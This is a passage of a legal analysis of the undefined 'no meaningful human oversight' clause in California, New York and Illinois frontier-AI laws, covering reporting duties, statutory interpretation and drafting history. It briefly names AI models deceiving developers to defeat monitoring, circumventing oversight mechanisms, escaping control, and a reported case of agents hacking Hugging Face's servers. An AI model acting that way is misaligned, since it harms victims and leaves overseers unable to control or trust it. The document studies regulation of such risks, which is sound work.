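# "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision": how to judge the standard in US frontier AI laws

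## The phrase, the laws that contain it and what turns on it

"No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" is a phrase in the US state laws that regulate developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It first became law in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), and New York and Illinois adopted the same words in 2026. The phrase is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", and most of the duties in these laws depend on that definition. Broadly, a devastating cyberattack or theft by an AI model can fall under the definition if no human meaningfully oversaw the model, and usually falls outside it if someone did. None of the three legislatures defined "meaningful" or the nouns that follow it, so developers, regulators and courts must interpret them.

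The laws cover few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" because developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for how well they do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the means to check their claims. Under this approach, the company is nearly always the first to decide what the phrase means.

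### How California defines catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 22757.11 of the California Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will materially contribute to harm above a high threshold. Harm passes that threshold if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

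- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons branch);
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it (the autonomous-conduct branch);
- evading the control of its developer or user (the loss-of-control branch).

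The quoted words (the "oversight clause") appear only in the autonomous-conduct branch, so human oversight matters only for cyberattacks and the four listed crimes, which do not include arson or vandalism. Under the other branches, a model can present a catastrophic risk by helping a terrorist group make nerve gas, even if a member of the group directs every step, or by escaping its developer's control, even while someone is watching. The branches can overlap. If an agent breaks out of a closed test environment and then attacks another company, the state may be able to rely on the escape without arguing about oversight.

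The definition excludes risks from information that a model gives out if anyone could find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion does not help a developer whose model chose and launched an attack, even if the model worked through other software, as agents routinely do. The Assembly committee noted that a fall in share value does not count as property loss. Property does include intangible property, so stolen data or digital funds could count.

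### Agents, approvals and agent chains

The oversight clause matters mainly because AI models can do more than produce text for people to read. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other computer systems. It may open files, run programs, send messages or spend money, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. An approval is a point at which the agent stops until a person permits the next action. The people who set up an agent can require an approval for every action, for a few risky ones, or for none.

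Suppose an engineer asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a company's servers. The engineer could be involved in any of three ways. In nominal approval, the engineer clicks "allow" for each of the agent's forty proposed commands without reading them. In standby control, the engineer approves nothing in advance but watches a live display with a stop button within reach. In after-the-fact review, the engineer reads the log the next morning, when the work is complete.

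Chains of agents make the clause harder to apply. The engineer instructs only the first agent, which divides the job among ten others, and some of those may recruit more. If the ninth agent breaks into a hospital's network, the engineer may have supervised the project with some care without knowing that agent existed. The clause has to cover all of these cases, and the only test in its text is whether there was "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

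### New York, Illinois and a shorter clause in Congress

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, signed a bill on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amending bill, as the New York State Senate published it, repealed the earlier article of the General Business Law and replaced it. The new article, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same threshold, branches and exclusions as SB 53 and an identical oversight clause.

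Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the oversight clause word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the whole definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Under the enacted text, unsupervised conduct counts as a catastrophic risk only when combined with large-scale harm. An agent that steals $10,000 with nobody watching has not brought about a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws. Summaries can mislead on this point. The law firm Clark Hill, for example, lists conduct without meaningful human oversight alongside mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, as though each were a catastrophic risk by itself.

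A similar bill is before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, covers conduct "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". It omits the word "supervision", and its long list of definitions doesn't include "oversight" or "intervention". Under the bill, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas the state laws require death or bodily injury. A federal regulator could therefore learn of many such incidents without deciding whether a human had meaningfully overseen the AI agents involved.

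California does not appear to have changed its own definition of catastrophic risk in 2026. OpenAI asked for a stronger law that August, a week before the legislative session ended (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But the definition is not among the main themes in the law firm WilmerHale's review of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those themes are data deletion, independent AI audits, litigation risk, children's safety and AI transparency.

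### Forecasting a risk and classifying an event

The definition describes a risk, but some of the duties based on it arise only after something has gone wrong. People applying it therefore have to use the same words to assess a future risk and to judge a past event.

When a developer assesses a new model, its staff must predict how many people will switch approvals off, how many will leave one agent directing others overnight, and whether the model could do harm above the threshold in those conditions. They can draw on capability tests, records of how customers used earlier models, and their own judgment. If it is foreseeable that customers will remove approval steps, and the resulting risk is material, the model presents a catastrophic risk, even if the developer's own product asks for approval at every step and the typical customer is careful.

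After an incident, the question is what the person running a particular agent on a particular day saw, permitted and could have stopped. Logs and witnesses can show this. The answer can differ from the forecast made before the incident. A developer may have been right to rate a model as dangerous when unsupervised, and then face a real attack in which an engineer had examined every command. The attack doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it falls outside the autonomous-conduct branch.

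The definition covers only foreseeable and material risks, so anyone who classifies a past event as a catastrophic risk come true must also ask what a developer could have foreseen beforehand, including whether the developer could have foreseen that nobody would be supervising.

### The duties that depend on the definition

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). California's Attorney General also enforces that state's civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The New York act rules out private lawsuits over violations.

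| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
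| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, for some employees | None | Yes, for some employees |

**Safety frameworks.** A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The safety staff who draft the framework are the first to apply the oversight clause, since they have to decide which capabilities would let a model do catastrophic harm on its own. The Attorney General can act later if the company publishes no adequate framework or breaks its own. In the first public dispute of this type, in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI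 disputes this and says its safety report merely clarified ambiguous language in its framework. The oversight clause could lead to similar disputes, since the legislature left its words undefined.

In Illinois, independent auditors will also interpret the phrase. From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor has a right to see the unredacted documents, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

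**Risk assessments.** Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. The phrase is hardest to apply to internal use, because the company's engineers supervise the agents, its safety staff decide whether that supervision is meaningful, and the summary sent to the state is confidential. The framework must also cover the risk that a model will get round "oversight mechanisms" during internal use, so a developer cannot assume that the supervision it has arranged will work. At least under the New York text, a large developer can face the civil penalty for failing to send a required summary, because the penalty applies to any document that the act requires a developer to publish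 or transmit.

**Incident reports.** Here a developer has the least time to think. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident, and all three states define that term by the same four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
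- harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The oversight clause does not affect the events that involve stolen weights or loss of control, where one injury is enough to require a report. It matters for the other two, because both refer back to catastrophic risk. For a cyberattack that injures nobody, the usual ground for a mandatory report is that a catastrophic risk has materialized, which on the natural reading means harm of more than $1 billion. Unless the model evaded control, the developer must then also decide whether a human meaningfully oversaw the attack.

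The company's incident team and lawyers make that decision first, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The official reporting form must include the reasons the event qualifies, so a developer that reports an event under the autonomous-conduct branch will have to put its reading of the clause in writing. A developer that decides the event doesn't qualify files nothing. Members of the public may also file reports, but they seldom know how closely an engineer was watching an agent. Outsiders will learn little from the reports that are filed. California's are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A handful of companies and agencies could therefore settle what the phrase means in practice without the public seeing it.

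New York requires every frontier developer to report, but under the law's penalty section, only large frontier developers can be penalized for not reporting.

**False statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. If a company announces that its agents pose no catastrophic risk because humans approve every action, the truth of the announcement depends on whether those approvals amount to meaningful oversight. The executive or lawyer who clears the announcement is therefore the first to apply the phrase, perhaps without noticing. The Attorney General might argue that the approvals were nominal and made the announcement misleading. The company would answer that it spoke reasonably and in good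 faith, which is a complete defense, and it is easy to make a reasonable mistake about an undefined phrase. The defense would look weaker if internal records showed that staff approved actions without looking at them.

**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed that group, and the Assembly committee recorded that it no longer included contractors. The employee is the first to judge whether the phrase applies, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who honestly and reasonably thinks that the human checks on an agent are a sham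 does not have to prove it. Reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the disclosure rules is also enough by itself, and in that case the oversight clause may never come up.

A retaliation case could bring the clause before a judge even if the Attorney General never acts on the underlying risk. The committee's summary of SB 53 lists no specific fine for retaliation. Illinois also protects covered employees, but New York's act has no such section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the section's removal to an earlier amendment of the bill.

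### An element of harm, not a duty to supervise

None of these duties requires anyone to supervise an AI agent. A developer may release a model that works for days without human attention and break none of the three laws, provided that the developer assesses the risk, publishes and reports what it must, and does not mislead anyone. The absence of oversight is one element in the description of a harm. Similarly, the old common law defined burglary as breaking into a house at night, so the hour helped determine which crime had taken place, but the law of burglary did not forbid people to go out at night.

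The laws penalize failures to assess, disclose or report, but not poor supervision itself. The clause is not limited to oversight by the developer, so a customer's negligence can also create work for the developer. For example, if a bank leaves an agent unattended and the agent causes a billion-dollar loss through a cyberattack, the developer may have to file the report. New York's act does not stop a large developer from arguing that somebody else is responsible for the harm, but the duty to report is separate from that responsibility.

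Close human direction can take a harmful event out of the autonomous-conduct branch. If a criminal uses a model to break into a payment network and personally checks every command, the attack arguably had meaningful human oversight, because the clause does not on its face require the overseer to have good intentions. The attack would then fall outside the branch however large the losses. This result is strange but defensible, since ordinary criminal law already deals with people who use tools to steal, and the branch seems to be aimed at harm that a model does on its own.

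A developer can still give itself a duty to supervise. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a framework promises that a trained engineer will review every high-risk action of an internal agent, skipping the review is a violation even if no harm follows. The company would be judged against what it had promised, regardless of whether the review was "meaningful" in the statutory sense.

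### No authoritative interpretation yet

As of December 5, 2026, there is no known court decision or published agency guidance on what the oversight clause means in any of the three states. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, but California's has been since January. The nearest thing to an official view came at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. We can learn little about oversight from that remark, because if the harm fell short of the statutory scale, nobody had to ask whether a human had been supervising. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group,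 was less sure of the result, and wrote in a commentary on all three state laws that the answer "seems far from clear".

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). The court would need to interpret the clause only if the state's claims or OpenAI's defense depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

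Regulators could act sooner, but their powers differ. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that companies can follow in place of the state's, and the Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Neither power extends to the oversight clause. Newsom's order of September 18, 2026 might change that, because it told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). New York gave its new office a general power to adopt rules that implement the act, so from January 2027 the office could define meaningful oversight by regulation. Of the three states' regulators, only this office has so clear a textual basis for doing so.

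## Reading the words: grammar, drafting changes and rules of construction

With no decision or regulation to follow, a court would begin with the words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In ordinary English, "no A, B, or C" means that all three are absent, so one meaningful form of human involvement is enough to take an event out of the autonomous-conduct branch. In a penalty action the Attorney General, as plaintiff, would ordinarily have to prove that all three were absent, although most of the evidence would be in the developer's or the customer's logs.

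The sentence also specifies what the human must have been overseeing. "With no meaningful human oversight" describes the conduct, which the next words identify as the cyberattack or the theft. A manager who reads weekly summaries has overseen a project, but may not have overseen anything an agent did to another company's server.

The text is less clear on whether "meaningful" describes all three nouns or only "oversight". If it described only "oversight", any human intervention, however slight, would defeat the element. A technician who restarted a frozen window during a billion-dollar theft would take the event out of the branch. For such lists, lawyers use the series-qualifier canon, a presumption that a modifier before a list applies to every item in it. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court applied the same idea to an insurance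 policy that covered "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. The court observed that most readers carry the first adjective through the whole series unless another adjective interrupts it.

The word "human" is further evidence that "meaningful" modifies all three nouns. "Human" must modify all three, because otherwise a monitoring program could supply the "supervision" and no person would be needed. If it does, it is hard to see why "meaningful", the word just before it, should modify only the first.

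### Three nouns with overlapping senses

Dictionaries tend to define "oversight" as supervision and "supervision" as overseeing, but ordinary usage distinguishes them a little better. Oversight can be distant and occasional, as when a board oversees a company. Supervision suggests someone closer to the work, who watches and directs it as it happens. Intervention is the act of stepping in and changing what is happening.

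Each noun also has legal uses. In corporate law, the duty of oversight described by the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Caremark* (1996) requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about the company's conduct, but they need not watch each transaction. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a person who directs other employees is a supervisor only if directing them takes "independent judgment" and is not "merely routine or clerical". In negligence law, an intervening act comes after the defendant's conduct and contributes to the harm. None of these uses governs the AI statutes, but the corporate use shows that oversight can be real without close monitoring, and the labor use shows that someone who only passes work along may not be supervising it.

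Under the canon against surplusage, courts should avoid a reading that makes a word redundant. "Intervention" already covers a person who steps in and changes the course of events, so "oversight" and "supervision" must cover some cases in which nobody stepped in, such as when a competent operator watched, understood and saw no reason to stop the agent. If a court required proof of an actual change, "oversight" and "supervision" would add nothing to "intervention".

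The canon supports little more than that. Legislators often string near-synonyms together to be safe, and the US Supreme Court accepted in *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019) that the better reading of a statute sometimes contains some redundancy. It would be unwise to rest an interpretation of the clause on a sharp distinction between "oversight" and "supervision". The pending federal bill leaves out "supervision" but may set the same standard as the state laws.

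### Two readings of "meaningful"

The serious disagreement is over the word "meaningful." On what may be called the quantity reading, the element is not met if a human had any involvement beyond trivial contact, such as paying for the account or switching on the server. On the quality reading, involvement counts only if it could have changed the outcome, so the person needs enough information to see a problem and enough time and power to act on it.

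The table applies both readings to four simple cases. In each, an agent commits a theft that causes a loss of more than $1 billion, and one person is involved.

| What the person did | Quantity reading | Quality reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "allow" for each of forty commands without reading them | Outside the branch | Inside, on the better view |
| Watched and understood a live display, had a working stop button and let the agent continue | Outside | Outside |
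| Watched a display that ran twenty minutes behind a theft lasting five | Outside | Inside |
| Gave one instruction on Friday and returned on Monday | Inside, unless instructing counts as supervising | Inside, unless instructing counts as supervising |

The quality reading widens developers' duties because it sets the higher standard for oversight. More conduct then counts as unsupervised, so a developer must assess, disclose and report more. The quality reading also makes forecasting harder. Besides estimating how often customers will leave an agent alone, as the quantity reading requires, safety staff must estimate how attentive customers will be when they do supervise it.

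The first row is hard to decide under the quality reading. The engineer who clicked forty times could have refused any command, and in that sense could have changed the outcome, but someone who has not read a command has no basis for refusing it. A developer would stress the power to refuse, while the state would stress the missing information. The fourth row depends instead on what the nouns mean. An instruction certainly affects the outcome, but it comes before the conduct, and people do not usually say that someone who orders work and then leaves is supervising it.

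The text slightly favors the quality reading. If the legislature had wanted the presence of any person to be enough, it could have come close to saying so with "no human oversight". The quantity reading does not make "meaningful" surplus, because the word would still exclude trivial contact. But that reading does not explain well why a click by someone who has not read the material is more than trivial.

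In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), "material" or "materially" describes the risk, the model's contribution to the harm, false statements and changes to a framework. "Meaningful" appears only in the oversight clause, which occurs twice in the act, once in the Business and Professions Code and once in the whistleblower provisions of the Labor Code. Courts often presume that a change of word signals a change of meaning. If "material" was the drafters' usual word for "enough to matter", they may have meant "meaningful" to describe something other than an amount. This is only weak evidence, because drafters also vary their adjectives without any plan.

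The framework provisions carry more weight. The legislature told large developers to plan for a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which shows it understood that oversight can formally exist but fail in practice. It would be odd to count an arrangement that a model had circumvented as meaningful oversight of what the model did next.

### How the wording changed

The earliest version of the clause was in SB 1047, a stricter California bill introduced in 2024 by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a model "autonomously engaging in conduct" that would be a serious or violent felony. In the version that passed, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the model had to act "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed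 the bill.

| Text | Date | Words about human involvement | Do they apply to cyberattacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, in committee | June 2024 | "autonomously" | No |
| SB 1047, as passed | August 2024 | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | March 2025 | "limited human intervention" | Yes, where the attack is a listed crime |
| RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | "no meaningful human intervention" | Yes, where the attack is a listed crime |
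| SB 53, in committee | July 2025 | "limited human intervention" | No |
| SB 53, as enacted | September 2025 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | March 2026 | The same as SB 53 | Yes |

The most important drafting change took place within SB 53, the bill that became law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version covered crimes committed "with limited human intervention" and, separately, the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a human was involved. By September, "limited" had become "no meaningful", "oversight" and "supervision" had returned alongside "intervention", the oversight clause also applied to cyberattacks, and the word "assist" was gone.

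California courts give weight to changes of this kind. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), an appeals court treated the legislature's rejection of a provision in the original bill as strong evidence that the final act should not be read to include it. A developer would therefore argue that conduct with only limited human involvement is no longer enough, and that the state cannot use "meaningful" to bring "limited" back. The treatment of cyberattacks supports this argument. The July text covered a hacker who used a model as an assistant, but the enacted text covers that hacker only if the model's own conduct was unsupervised. The weapons branch, by contrast, still applies to a model that merely gives "expert-level assistance".

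The two words can measure different things, which weakens the inference. "Limited" measures how much human involvement there was, while "meaningful" can measure what it was worth, so the new wording does not simply cover fewer of the same cases. If one expert studies and approves the single decisive step in an attack, the involvement is limited but meaningful, so the old wording would cover the attack and the new wording would not. Forty unread approvals may have the opposite result, because they are hardly limited in number but may have no meaning. The change clearly removed some cases from the branch, but that doesn't show that it removed every case of nominal approval.

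There is also little official explanation of the change. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. Its one example was merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", and it did not discuss the oversight clause. In the same analysis, the committee attributed the danger of frontier models to their ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting". The state could quote "minimal" to argue that a little human involvement does not take an event out of the branch. But the same sentence appears in the committee's July analysis, written when the bill still used "limited", so the committee may have copied it from there.

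**From SB 1047 to SB 53.** SB 53 lists the same three nouns as SB 1047, so the drafters probably worked from the older bill and deliberately replaced "limited" with "no meaningful". That points toward a narrower branch. But this is weak evidence, because SB 1047 never became law and would have done much more, including forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The California Supreme Court said in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of what a legislature intended. Still, the change from "autonomously" to a list of human activities suggests that the phrase was meant to spell out when a model was acting on its own.

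The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally said "limited human intervention". The version that passed, under the same title, said "no meaningful human intervention". New York made this change before California did, and California may have taken "no meaningful" from New York, although no published record confirms it.

The passed version also had a separate rule for harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicted. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Because of that rule, the words "no meaningful human intervention" did not have to settle how much blame belonged to a criminal user. The amended act has no equivalent rule, so developers have a reason to argue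 that the oversight clause settles that question too, although its first drafters did not rely on it for that.

The 2026 amendment added "oversight" and "supervision" to New York's single noun. Taken alone, this narrows the branch, since a developer now has two more ways to defeat the element. But there is little sign that New York's legislators chose the extra nouns for their own sake. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and MultiState described a compromise that replaced much of the original text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. When one state borrows another's statute, courts often presume that it also adopted the first state's judicial interpretations, but that presumption doesn't help here because California's courts had not interpreted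 the text.

**A user's request.** Both SB 1047, in its June 2024 form, and the original RAISE Act listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident. The drafters had this phrase for conduct that nobody had requested but did not use it in the definition of harm, which suggests that a model could act without meaningful human intervention even when a user had requested the work. Neither phrase survives in the enacted definitions, so a court could not treat the contrast as part of the law. The contrast is still some of the better evidence on the case in the fourth row of the first table, where a person gave one instruction and left.

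### The comparison with the loss-of-control branch

A developer can argue against the quality reading by pointing out that the loss-of-control branch has no oversight test. One reason to require effective oversight is the fear that a model will defeat its overseers and its developer will then say that humans were present throughout. The loss-of-control branch already covers that case, so a court has less need to stretch the autonomous-conduct branch and can give the oversight clause a plainer meaning.

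The same comparison also limits the developer's argument. The autonomous-conduct branch must cover something that the loss-of-control branch does not, and the obvious candidate is an obedient agent. If a user tells an agent to obtain money by any means and goes on holiday, and the agent steals it, the agent has not evaded anyone's control. If the user's instruction itself counted as meaningful supervision, this theft would fall outside both branches. So would nearly every other theft by an agent, because a person starts almost every agent. The autonomous-conduct branch would then apply mainly to models that had departed from their instructions, and the loss-of-control branch already covers many of those. The canon against surplusage weighs strongly against that reading.

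The structure as a whole supports a middle position. The first instruction is not enough to count as meaningful oversight, and the state can deal with a model that escapes a careful overseer without using the oversight clause. The structure gives little help with the cases in between, where people click without reading or watch without understanding. It also doesn't settle which humans count, since one branch names the "developer or user" and the other refers only to "human" oversight.

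### Liberal and strict construction

If text, history and structure leave a real doubt, judges may turn to presumptions about the kind of statute before them. California's legislature wrote one into section 5 of SB 53, which provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The findings describe those purposes as transparency and timely warning, and mention risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking as an example. Construing the act liberally for those purposes would bring more events within it, which favors the quality reading.

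The leading California case, *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), supports the same conclusion. The state sued faucet makers under Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals that the state enforces with civil penalties. The California Supreme Court held that tap water could be a "source of drinking water", and said that courts generally give civil statutes meant to protect the public a broad reading that favors that purpose.

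Developers would respond with *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), in which a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities faced a penalty of $100 for each day of the cutoff. The same court said it had disfavored ever-mounting penalties and had narrowly read the statutes that allow them. The argument for reading SB 53 narrowly is weaker, because its penalty is capped, depends on the severity of the violation, does not grow by the day and falls only on companies with very large revenues.

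The state can also point to the Labor Code, where the same clause helps decide which employees the law protects from retaliation. Courts tend to read employee protections generously. The legislature enacted the same words in both codes on the same day, so a judge would need a good reason to read them more narrowly in one than in the other.

New York's law is less clear. *A. 9449*, the New York State Assembly's version of the 2026 amendment, follows many of California's findings but omits the reference to malicious uses and malfunctions, and it has no instruction to construe the act liberally. The state can still rely on the general rule that courts read remedial statutes liberally. In *People v. Lexington Sixty-First Associates* (1976), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, applied that rule to the Martin Act, a securities fraud law that, like the AI law, is in the General Business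 Law and enforced by the Attorney General.

A developer would rely on the older rule that courts read penal statutes strictly. New York's Penal Law sets that rule aside for its own provisions, but the RAISE Act is not part of the Penal Law. It is debatable whether a civil penalty makes a disclosure statute "penal". The 2026 amendment weakened the case for that label by cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). On balance, the presumptions favor the quality reading in both states, firmly in California and weakly in New York.

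### Vagueness

A company facing a penalty might argue that "meaningful" is too vague to enforce. Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it covers and to set some standard for the officials who apply it. The argument would probably fail as an attack on the whole clause. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that courts tolerate more imprecision in economic regulation, because businesses can study the law in advance, and in laws with civil penalties, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe than under criminal law.

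New York's Court of Appeals rejected a vagueness challenge to similar wording in *People v. Stuart* (2003). The stalking statute in that case applied to someone who acted "for no legitimate purpose". The legislature had not defined those words, but the court upheld the statute because an ordinary person could understand them. "No meaningful human oversight" also uses an undefined adjective after "no", and the companies that must apply it have engineers and lawyers to help them. California's Supreme Court also rejected a vagueness challenge in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), where it read the terms of an injunction against gang members in context instead of one by one.

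The objection is stronger against some duties than others. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) struck down part of a federal sentencing law that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. The Court said that it did not doubt laws that apply a qualitative standard, such as "substantial risk", to real conduct. Judging whether a particular engineer meaningfully oversaw a particular attack applies a standard to real conduct in this way. Forecasting whether unknown customers will meaningfully oversee a new model is closer to estimating the risk of an imagined crime, although the developer will have tests and usage records that the judges in *Johnson* lacked.

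The penalty for failing to report is the most open to challenge, because the good-faith defense for misleading statements does not cover a developer's wrong decision not to file a report. Business groups raised related objections in a letter while the bill was pending. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) reprints part of the letter in an analysis for the final votes. That part calls the whistleblower standard of "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective and complains that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. It does not mention the oversight clause.

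A judge who took these concerns seriously would probably adopt a narrower reading, since courts prefer to interpret a statute of doubtful validity in a way that keeps it valid. That would favor the quantity reading, because it is easier to establish whether a person took part than whether the person could have changed the result. A judge could also keep the quality reading and reduce the penalty for an honest mistake, since both states tie the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

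### How far courts would follow an agency

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies on ambiguous statutes, but that decision does not bind state courts interpreting state law. California's rule comes from *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the legislature has given an agency power to make law through regulations, courts enforce a regulation that is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. If an agency only offers its view of what a statute means, courts decide the meaning themselves and give the agency's view as much weight as its care, consistency and expertise deserve.

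The Office of Emergency Services is in the weaker position because its rulemaking power does not cover the oversight clause. Its guidance on what "meaningful" requires might carry some weight if engineers and lawyers had prepared it carefully. But a court could refuse to give that guidance effect under *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), in which the California Supreme Court gave no effect to a labor agency's general enforcement policy, which the agency had adopted without the public notice and comment that state law requires for regulations. An official's remark at a hearing would carry very little weight.

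A rule from New York's office would start with much better support because the office has general rulemaking power. But the Court of Appeals held in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980) that courts owe an agency little deference on questions of pure statutory reading and more when the answer depends on the agency's special knowledge. It rejected a regulation of the state's insurance superintendent, whose department later became part of the Department of Financial Services. A court might likewise reject a rule that merely defined "meaningful" as "effective". It would have more reason to defer if the office based its rule on evidence about how fast agents act, how much a reviewer can read and when a stop command arrives too late.

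A more recent case favors the department, which had required insurance agents and brokers to act in the consumer's best interest when recommending life insurance and annuities. The brokers' association argued that the rule exceeded the department's power and was too vague to follow. A lower appeals court agreed that it was too vague, but the Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2022 and upheld the rule. If the new office would rather not test its power, it could use its annual report, which from 2028 may recommend changes to the act, to ask the legislature to define the phrase.

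## What the debate over autonomous weapons offers

A judge who finds these presumptions inconclusive may look for another field in which people have argued about what makes human involvement "meaningful". The longest such argument is about weapons. "Meaningful human control" is a proposed standard for how far humans must govern weapons that select and attack targets. Diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have disputed its meaning since it entered the debate in 2013, twelve years before California enacted SB 53. Their work adds some useful detail to the quality reading, but it can't give a court a settled definition because states have never agreed on one.

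### From a British campaign to the UN talks

The British government had promised that humans would always control the country's weapons. In April 2013 Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons, objected that this promise meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind. The organization proposed "meaningful human control" over each individual attack.

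The phrase soon reached Geneva, where states discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Informal meetings began in 2014. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any wording.

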